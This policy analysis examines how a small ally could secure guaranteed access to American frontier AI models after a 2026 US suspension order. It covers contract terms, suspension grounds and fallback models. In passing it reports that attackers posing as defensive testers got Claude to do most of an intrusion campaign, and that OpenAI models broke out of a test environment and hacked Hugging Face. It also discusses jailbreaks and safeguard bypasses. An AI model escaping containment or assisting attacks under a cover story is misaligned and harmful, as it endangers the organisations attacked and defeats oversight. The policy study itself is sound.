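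The San Francisco Declaration gave the EU a second chance to use its signature as leverage in November. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that European governments objected to the declaration's vague definitions, its use of the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* warns that Europe may have to coordinate restrictions with Washington without equivalent guarantees of access to technology. If the EU signs after only the definitions are changed, it will have given up its leverage on access a second time.

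### Bargaining as a group

Allies acting together can withhold more than any one of them can alone. Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* argues that Europe could make better use of its leading AI and chip firms if its governments took a common position on export controls. Canada announced a plan before the June order to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies, and after the order its prime minister, Mark Carney, called for countries to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Reiners writes that by October the EU and Canada were looking to combine their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI.

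Washington may try to discourage this. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which tells partners that Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft never names China, so officials could use the same words against a European and Canadian scheme. Reuters could not establish whether officials would send the letter. Leicht expects Washington to act more quietly, by offering one member, most likely Britain, data centres and an export-control exemption if it leaves the group.

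Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing four days before the June order, propose a coalition that includes the United States. Canada's hydroelectric power, Australia's sunshine and European savings would supply what America lacks, and companies could move projects away from places where voters oppose data centres. The United States, its main allies and India together generate considerably more electricity than China. Washington would then lose something by breaking with the group. But the proposed coalition is a loose network without a formal structure, so allies would still need a separate agreement on what happens when one member cuts off the others.

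### A frontier model of their own

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, propose that mid-sized economies end their dependence on foreign AI by pooling chips, researchers and data to train a frontier model, with guaranteed access for members. They argue that countries that adopt foreign models are open to coercion, while those that hold back fall behind. They also argue that the partnership would strengthen its members in negotiations even if it never took the lead.

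In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht estimated that such a project would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, and that every six months of delay would add $100 billion. He called the figure an educated guess and said Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford it together. According to Brookings, five American companies are expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone.

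Abecassis and colleagues project much smaller costs of $6.6 billion for a leading training run in 2028 and $20.6 billion for the cluster that performs it. These estimates cover a single run and a single cluster, while Leicht's covers several years of competition at the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues accept that leading laboratories may undertake several such projects a year, but they expect better methods to make up for part of the gap in spending. If they are wrong about the methods, Leicht's figure is more realistic.

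Leicht estimates that, besides money, the project needs about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. In July the EU opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories". If each held 100,000 chips, as earlier plans envisaged, seven would hold 700,000. Brookings does not expect the first to open before about mid-2028. Nearly all the chips would come from American companies, and the engineers would want American coding tools. Washington could refuse both, and Leicht sees little reason for it to supply them for a foreign equivalent of Fable that it could not control, weeks after blocking the American one. It could also retaliate on trade or intelligence sharing.

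The coalition would be fragile. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees. He suggests that members contribute most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, so that nobody gains by leaving. Brookings contrasts two European precedents. Airbus had its own balance sheet, a duty to deliver aircraft and customers with binding orders, while the cloud project Gaia-X spent years on standards and produced no competitor to the American companies.

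Joint ownership does not guarantee supply either. In the 1970s, Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, the French-led uranium enrichment group, with a right to a tenth of its output. Iran's revolutionary government cancelled the purchases but later asked for the fuel, and France refused to deliver it. The two countries settled the dispute in 1991 with a payment to Iran. A country that hosted the computers running the jointly owned model would have similar power over the other owners.

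Safety is another argument for a joint model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point out in *Access is Not Safety* that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face. A guarantee of access would let Sweden use such a model but give it no say in how the developer trains or contains it, while a partner in a joint project would have a say. They also report that new methods let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, though nobody has yet shown the most promising of them at the largest scale. However, another frontier developer would be another possible source of accidents and theft. Forethought, which advises against a separate frontier model, lists racing and greater difficulty controlling biological weapons among the drawbacks of spreading power more widely.

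### Does an exit option strengthen a guarantee or replace it?

The clearest evidence that an alternative supplier changes American policy comes from China. Reiners notes that the administration relaxed its limits on Nvidia's sales there in 2025, arguing that the limits would only hand the market to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. American allies had no such alternative, so they mostly returned to the same suppliers in July 2026.

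As an invented example, suppose allied customers spend $10 billion a year on American models, and Washington stops the service for a month. If the customers have no alternative, they all return, and American companies lose about $0.8 billion. If a tested fallback can do 60% of the work, and a third of that work stays with the fallback afterwards, the companies lose another $2 billion every year. A fallback that is good enough for routine work therefore makes a promise of access more expensive to break. An ally with a fallback would also concede less to get service back, so Washington would have less to gain by coercion.

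The fallback does not need to match frontier models to make a cut-off more costly. Leicht suggests that European allies could use a developer slightly behind the frontier, such as France's Mistral, as a shared reserve. He warns against protecting it with rules that push ministries and firms onto weaker tools. ICLE makes the same complaint about the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would steer sensitive public-sector work away from suppliers tied to the United States and other non-EU countries. In the extreme, a country that moved away from these suppliers too early would end its own access to frontier AI.

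Forethought argues that China is the only other source of frontier AI, and that only a willingness to turn to it gives allies real bargaining power. The threat could easily backfire. In June, American officials reportedly hesitated over a South Korean company because of its Chinese links, so a more believable threat to turn to China would give Washington a better reason to leave an ally off the next list. A shared European or Canadian fallback carries less of that risk, as long as its operators keep the weights and chips secure.

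For the next few years, an exit option can support a guarantee but not replace it. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start, plans its first major model for around fiscal 2028 and will train on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so its timetable also depends on American export policy. If a joint model reached the frontier, its members would need access to American models much less. They might still want that access as a backup for outages, as satellite receivers use both GPS and Galileo. They would also have to decide when to withhold their own model from a member whose systems had been hacked.

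## What should an access agreement say, and when may access be suspended?

A tested fallback strengthens an ally's position in negotiating a guarantee, but the ally still has to decide what to ask for. Norland, an invented country, is a small European ally of the United States. It has the 20,000 critical staff from the earlier sizing example, who need about 1,850 chips at their busiest hour. Its national cyber agency is negotiating with one American provider and the Commerce Department because neither can guarantee access alone.

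### Which model, how much of it, and for whom

An agreement that names a specific model soon goes out of date. If Norland had secured access to Fable 5 by name in June 2026, it would have been a version behind by September. Norland would do better to ask for whatever model American hospitals are using at the time, and for a minimum version no more than six months behind the best model on general sale, because with a longer lag it could download a model about as good for free.

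The provider could keep the promised model running but make it much less useful by filtering more requests or cutting usage limits. Lawyers deal with such workarounds by naming them in the contract. OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War limits the surveillance of Americans, and a sentence beginning "For the avoidance of doubt" extends the limit to personal data the department buys commercially. Norland's agreement could similarly count the service as interrupted whenever the model solves fewer than 90% of the test cases it solved at signing.

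The parties must also agree on the level of access. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for outside testers, recommends a shared vocabulary for levels of access, from black-box to white-box. A black-box user sends requests and reads the answers, while a white-box user can examine the model's inner workings. Norland's hospitals need only black-box access, so the provider doesn't have to send the weights abroad.

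A monthly total of tokens protects users poorly because an emergency concentrates a month's demand into days. Norland should ask for a peak rate, which is 1.85 million tokens a second under the earlier assumptions. The parties should revise the rate every year because staff who start using AI agents may need ten times as many tokens each.

The June order barred people by nationality, and Norland's hospitals employ nurses from many countries. The list of eligible users should therefore cover everyone who works for a listed organisation, as the 26 June exemption did for American organisations. Washington will want a veto, and Norland can accept one if US officials must use it within 30 days of receiving the list and give a reason. Norland also needs a promise that its hospitals will be in the same priority class as American hospitals, but no more than that on priority.

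### Starting, pausing and ending the service

Whoever declares the emergency controls the guarantee. If Washington does, Norland has little more than a temporary arrangement, but Norland might declare an emergency whenever the service is slow. Under the oil treaty of 1974, sharing started first and objections came later. Norland can copy that with a trigger the provider can measure, such as four hours without service for listed users. The agency would declare the emergency, the provider would check its own records, and priority service would begin within an hour. If a panel later found the declaration unjustified, Norland would pay triple for what it had used.

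Usage data cannot show that Norland needs a restricted model it has never had. The agency would instead have to certify that it faces an attack its current tools cannot handle, and Washington would have twelve hours to object in writing. If Washington did not reply, the provider could go ahead, so officials could no longer refuse a request by ignoring it.

The think tank CEPA notes that customers had no warning or transition period in June. The law firm Bristows advises lawyers to review the clauses on suspension, export control and events beyond the parties' control. Norland could ask for six months' notice before the provider retires a model, a year's notice before either side ends the agreement, and written reasons within 24 hours of an emergency suspension. An ally can fairly ask for at least as much warning as Washington is already discussing with a rival. VOA's *US, nine partners sign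 SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in September Treasury Secretary Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents, though it was not yet operating in mid-November.

A fixed term would let Washington ask for something new at each renewal, so Norland would prefer no end date. Woodward and Rogoyski expect that another company, perhaps with different costs and plans, would probably buy a failing AI developer. The duty to serve Norland should therefore pass to whoever acquires the model.

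Norland could rent 200 chips all year for about $5.3 million, at $3 an hour each, and pay perhaps $1 million for the right to displace other work from 1,650 more. A fortnight of full use would add $1.7 million. Without an agreement, it would pay nothing until an emergency, then perhaps three times the usual rent, or $5.6 million for the same fortnight. Even in a year with one emergency, the agreement would cost more, at about $7.9 million, but Norland would be certain of access.

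Once a year, the agency would cut off its usual service for a day and invoke the agreement as a drill. The parties must decide beforehand what happens if the provider misses the agreed rate. The provider could, for example, refund a quarter of the annual fee and repeat the drill within a month.

### What Norland would owe in return

Attackers can pose as defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and linked to the Chinese state. The attackers told Claude they were doing defensive security testing. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations, and the group broke into a few of them. A key stolen from Norland's cyber agency would make that cover story more convincing.

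RUSI's principles for outside testers suit Norland too. Each user should get only the access the job requires, share as little data as possible, and lose access after a set time. A hospital's key would give access to the ordinary model. Only named analysts at the agency could use a version with fewer safeguards, and their access would lapse after 14 days. Woodward and Rogoyski add precautions for AI agents, such as limiting what they can log in to and keeping them on a separate part of the network.

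Data sharing is harder to settle. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. Norland's hospitals may be unable to allow that for patient records. The agency could instead keep the records in Norland and, within hours, send the provider any that relate to a particular suspicion, though the provider would then notice some misuse later.

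Norland should also receive information in return. The White House's AI task force announced in October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Norland could ask for a copy of any report about a model it uses.

### Could a guarantee keep a dangerous model running?

Unlike an oil supplier, an AI provider may discover serious new dangers in its product months after delivery. If someone finds a prompt that makes a model write working attacks on hospital software, attackers can keep using it while officials give notice, collect evidence and hold hearings. Early evidence is usually thin, so requiring proof before suspension delays action when speed matters most. Attackers would also target any accounts that stay open for protected foreign users. A company that owes damages for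 stopping the service has a reason to believe that the flaw is minor. Digital Watch, a digital-policy news service, says that too low a standard for suspension makes access unpredictable, while too high a standard may leave dangerous systems available.

A penalty for shutting down a model could distort the decision to do so. Suppose, hypothetically, that a shutdown costs users $10 million a day, and leaving a truly dangerous model running costs $500 million a day. A shutdown is worthwhile whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds 10/500, or 2%. If the decision-maker must also pay a penalty of $15 million a day for a shutdown, the threshold rises to 25/500, or 5%. When the chance is between 2% and 5%, the guarantee keeps a model running that should be shut down.

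A promise of a fallback has the opposite effect, because officials who know that Norland's hospitals will be on another model within an hour can act on weaker evidence. If an earlier model can do 80% of the users' work, a shutdown costs only $2 million a day, and withdrawal is worthwhile at 0.4%. The agreement should therefore promise a service rather than a particular model. A penalty should be due only if the replacement does not arrive, or if officials skip the explanations and tests they owe afterwards.

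Under such terms, the provider or the Commerce Department could withdraw a model from everyone immediately, without proof, by citing one of a few listed grounds. These might be a way to bypass the safeguards, theft of the weights, or a model acting outside its instructions. Misuse by one user would justify revoking only that user's key, and a dispute over tariffs or digital regulation would not be grounds for suspending access.

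The objection is still partly right, because an analyst looking for a flaw that only the newest model can find has no adequate fallback, and Norland would push for an exemption. The US government may also block a model and then restore access only for organisations it trusts, as it did with Mythos 5 on 26 June. That can be reasonable, because a provider can monitor a hundred organisations more closely than millions of customers. But if Norland's agency has passed the same inspection as the American organisations, it should regain access too.

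### Remedies short of a shutdown

The table sets out four levels of response that Rasser proposes, and its last column applies them to Norland.

| What testers find | Rasser's remedy | What Norland's listed users keep |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow way round the safeguards | A patch and monitoring | Everything |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditions on use, narrower access, more logging | Everything, with closer logging |
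| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, compulsory repairs | The model for inspected teams, an earlier one for the rest |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review, escalation among agencies | An earlier model or another developer's |

*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) proposes starting with the routine that security researchers follow for software flaws. The government would tell the company about the problem in confidence and give it a set time to repair the safeguards. If the repair failed, officials would require extra protection around the dangerous function alone, or limit the strongest models to approved users. The government could order an immediate global shutdown only if there were a credible risk of catastrophe.

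Officials and companies need a common measure of severity to choose a level. Anthropic proposes scoring how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, had proposed a similar rating, like the scores security teams give software flaws.

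Scores alone would not have settled the June dispute. On a scale of one to five, the technique that Amazon's researchers found might get 1 for capability and 1 for breadth, because Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same things. It might get 4 for ease of use, since it consisted of asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws, and 3 for how easily others could find it, since the think tank CNAS (2026) writes that researchers at several other companies had reportedly also bypassed the safeguards. The average is just over 2, which suggests a patch, but an official who went by the highest score might order a shutdown. The parties should agree in advance on how to combine the scores.

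Rasser would give testers 72 hours to check an urgent claim, after which the government could order a temporary remedy. The government would have to publish its findings in unclassified form, with a written decision due within 30 days, and orders would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. He thinks three days is enough because the testers would check a single claim against results they already hold, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has completed more than 40 evaluations. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) would let Commerce enforce a restriction only if CAISI had issued a written finding. Congressional committees would see the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence.

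These rules would have made the June order easier to contest, but the 30-day limits would not have ended it sooner, because the controls lasted only 18 days. Norland should ask for a shorter timetable for its listed users, with reasons within 24 hours, a test within 72 hours, and an order that lapses after ten days unless a retest shows that the flaw remains. It can't rely on general rules, because both plans need Congress to act. The administration reportedly finished its own voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026).

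Anthropic's repair shows how an agreement could limit a suspension to one function and move users to an earlier model for that function. When Fable 5 returned, its new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. For each blocked request, the filter notified the user and passed the request to the older Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 still answered all other requests. If the Commerce Department had been free to restrict only the affected function, most customers would hardly have noticed, although Anthropic needed part of the 18 days to train the filter.

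### Where these clauses fail

Moving users to an earlier model does not help if that model has the same flaw. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all find the software vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the one working attack. If that attack had been a grave threat, switching Norland's hospitals to Opus 4.8 would not have removed it. The agreement should require testers to check the fallback for the same flaw within 72 hours. It should also name a second fallback from another developer.

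Maldonado instead argues from the overlap that, before restricting an American model, the government should show that no open-weight or foreign model already has the ability in question. Otherwise, she argues, the restriction brings no security and drives users towards models that no American authority can switch off. Her test is useful but too generous to developers. An ability that takes 64 chips and an expert to extract from a free model is more dangerous in a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone. Developers whose models share an ability could also each point to the others to avoid fixing their own.

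Blocking one function can hurt defenders as well. CERT Polska wrote scripts to confirm flaws it suspected in MikroTik's routers, and a filter against attack code might have stopped that work. The provider can exempt vetted analysts, but attackers will then try to steal the analysts' keys.

If officials must produce new evidence to renew an order, a restriction could expire while the flaw remains, because the old evidence is still the only evidence. It would be better to renew the order only if the model fails a retest. Officials who control the testing office might still extend the restriction indefinitely by repeatedly failing a model they dislike, so Norland should ask for a second laboratory, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to repeat the test. Rasser wants allied governments to start recognising one another's security evaluations, which would give the second result some standing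 in Washington.

Publishing the full reasons for a suspension may teach attackers the technique that prompted it, so the agency should receive the full reasons in confidence and the public should receive a summary. If thieves have copied the weights, no clause in the agreement helps, because a shutdown cuts off everyone except the thieves.

### Who judges a suspension, and who pays?

A panel can decide whether officials had a ground for suspension listed in the agreement, whether American users were in the same position, and whether the fallback arrived. It cannot make an American company serve Norland against a valid American order. The two sides should choose three panelists with security clearance when they sign the agreement, and give them five days to rule. If the ruling is only advisory, Washington is more likely to accept the panel but also more likely to ignore its ruling.

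An ordinary refund is too small to matter to the provider. At peak use, Norland would buy about $5,550 of computing an hour. If the provider had to forfeit twenty times that amount for each hour without a fallback, 18 days would cost it about $48 million. It could deposit that sum in advance with a bank in a third country.

The United States is unlikely to post a deposit, so Norland could instead make some of its own promises conditional. If it has agreed to put American defence orders first or to copy American limits on sales to China, those duties could pause automatically when the panel finds that the Commerce Department broke the agreement. Norland would still have to be willing to let them pause, even though it relies on the United States for its defence.

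### One ally, two arrangements

The table shows what Norland might realistically obtain under each kind of arrangement.

| Term | Standing arrangement | Temporary arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | The one American hospitals use, at most six months behind the best on sale | Whatever the grantor names, perhaps the newest |
| Volume | At least 1.85 million tokens a second at peak | What the provider can spare |
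| Trigger | Norland's agency declares after a measured loss of service | Washington and the provider agree that there is an emergency |
| Eligible users | An agreed list, with staff of any nationality | Organisations named in a letter |
| Priority | The same class as American critical users | The provider's choice |
| Price | About $6.3 million a year, plus use | The market price on the day |
| Duration | No end date | 14 days, renewable |
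| Notice | A year to leave, six months to retire a model, reasons for a suspension in 24 hours | None |
| Security duties | Yearly inspection, records kept for 30 days, prompt incident reports | Whatever officials ask for at the time |
| Grounds for suspension | A short list, by model or function | Any |
| Fallback service | An earlier model within an hour, then another developer's | None |
| Disputes | A panel that rules in five days | A diplomatic protest |
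| Penalty | The provider's deposit, and a pause in Norland's own duties | None |
| Drills | Yearly | None |

The standing arrangement is faster because Norland's users already have keys and a place in the queue. Under a temporary one, officials first have to agree that there is an emergency and then vet the users. In June the Commerce Department took two weeks to exempt organisations in its own country.

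A temporary grant is more flexible. Washington might give Norland access to its newest model for ten days even if it would never promise that access for ten years. It might also give an ally under attack far more than 1,850 chips' worth of service, so the standing rate should be a minimum.

Norland is most exposed to pressure if it has to ask for access during an emergency. In 2025, the United States resumed sharing intelligence with Ukraine on the day Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal. Friendly governments have to lobby too. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Britain regained early testing of American models after its AI minister lobbied for it. A standing agreement moves most of the bargaining to quieter times, though Washington could still threaten to give notice to end it.

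The two arrangements also encourage different kinds of preparation. Without a promise of access, Norland has good reason to maintain its own fallback but little reason to pass an American security inspection in advance, and the provider has no reason to keep chips ready. Under a standing arrangement, Norland might neglect its fallback. Compulsory drills for both the service and the fallback would correct some of that neglect.

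### Standing access to the old model, temporary access to the new

Norland could combine the two. A model would join the standing arrangement after six months on general sale, if no severe flaw remained open. For newer or more restricted models, the agency's vetted analysts would apply under the twelve-hour rule and get access for 14 days at a time. The European Union was in a similar position by accident in July 2026. A Commission spokesman told Axios that the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos.

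The waiting period gives testers and users time to find faults. If they find half of the remaining serious flaws every two months, an eighth will still be undiscovered after six months. That rate is a guess, and a provider with good records could give a better estimate. A longer wait would make the guarantee safer but less useful.

The mixed design would hurt the cyber agency most, because a new model's advantage is greatest in its first months. Hospitals and grid operators lose much less by waiting. The analysts who most need a gain in capability like Mythos Preview's would depend on Washington's discretion to get it. That is probably the right place to leave some discretion, since nobody yet knows much about a model that is three days old.

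### A repeat of June 2026

The Commerce Department's letter reaches the provider at 11:21 on a Friday night, Norland time. As in June, it bars foreigners from a model released three days earlier. Norland's hospitals carry on with the established model, but they would have done so without the standing arrangement, because Anthropic's other models stayed available in June. Some hospitals may already have moved to the new model, since British lawmakers noted, according to Maldonado, that hospitals were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. The guarantee would give those hospitals only the older model.

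The agreement matters more if the letter covers every model the provider sells. Under a temporary arrangement, Norland's ministers would spend the weekend telephoning Washington, and if the June precedent holds, American organisations would regain access first. Under a standing arrangement, the provider could keep listed users connected without asking permission, as long as American export rules exempt those users and the letter leaves the exemption in place. If the letter overrides the exemption, Norland is due an explanation by Saturday night, and the restriction on its listed users should lapse after ten days. Until then, the hospitals would need their locally stored model.

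### A war in which the provider needs its own capacity

Suppose the United States goes to war, and its armed forces use priority orders to take 30,000 of a provider's 100,000 chips, leaving 70,000. American critical users ask for 80,000, and ten allies ask for 1,850 each. If Norland has only a temporary arrangement, the provider serves Americans first and has nothing left for it. If all ten allies have standing arrangements that put them in the American class, everyone in that class gets about 71% of what they asked for, and Norland gets the capacity of about 1,315 chips.

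Washington could upset that division by giving American hospitals priority ratings as well. Norland's own order would need to have been rated before the war, and even then the promise would be at its weakest. Officials might see little reason to share if Norland had stayed out of the war, though they might choose to give it more than the treaty rate if it were the country under attack. An enemy could also destroy the data centre, and neither arrangement would then provide anything without spare machines elsewhere.

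### A serious flaw in the model

If criminals use a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities, to attack hospital software, the provider should switch the model off for everyone, including Norland, within minutes. Both arrangements allow this. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when it restored the model, but it had warned in June that someone would probably find one eventually.

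The agency learns of the shutdown from its users and of the reason from the press if it has only a temporary arrangement. Under a standing arrangement, the provider moves the hospitals to the earlier model within an hour. Within a day the agency has a confidential account of the technique and can search Norland's networks for attacks that used the technique. By the third day testers know whether the earlier model has the same flaw. If it does, the provider shuts that model down too, and the hospitals switch to another developer's model or to the one they have stored. The standing arrangement also requires the agency to check the records of thousands of Norland accounts for misuse.

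The agency's analysts are in the hardest position, because the criminals keep the attacks they have already written while the analysts lose what may be the best tool for finding the security holes those attacks use. Woodward and Rogoyski want providers to keep access open for allied cyber agencies even when they restrict it for everyone else. The provider could restore the model for a few inspected teams on separate machines, with a person reviewing each request. The agreement can include Norland's analysts among those teams, but the US government would still decide when it was safe to switch the model on.
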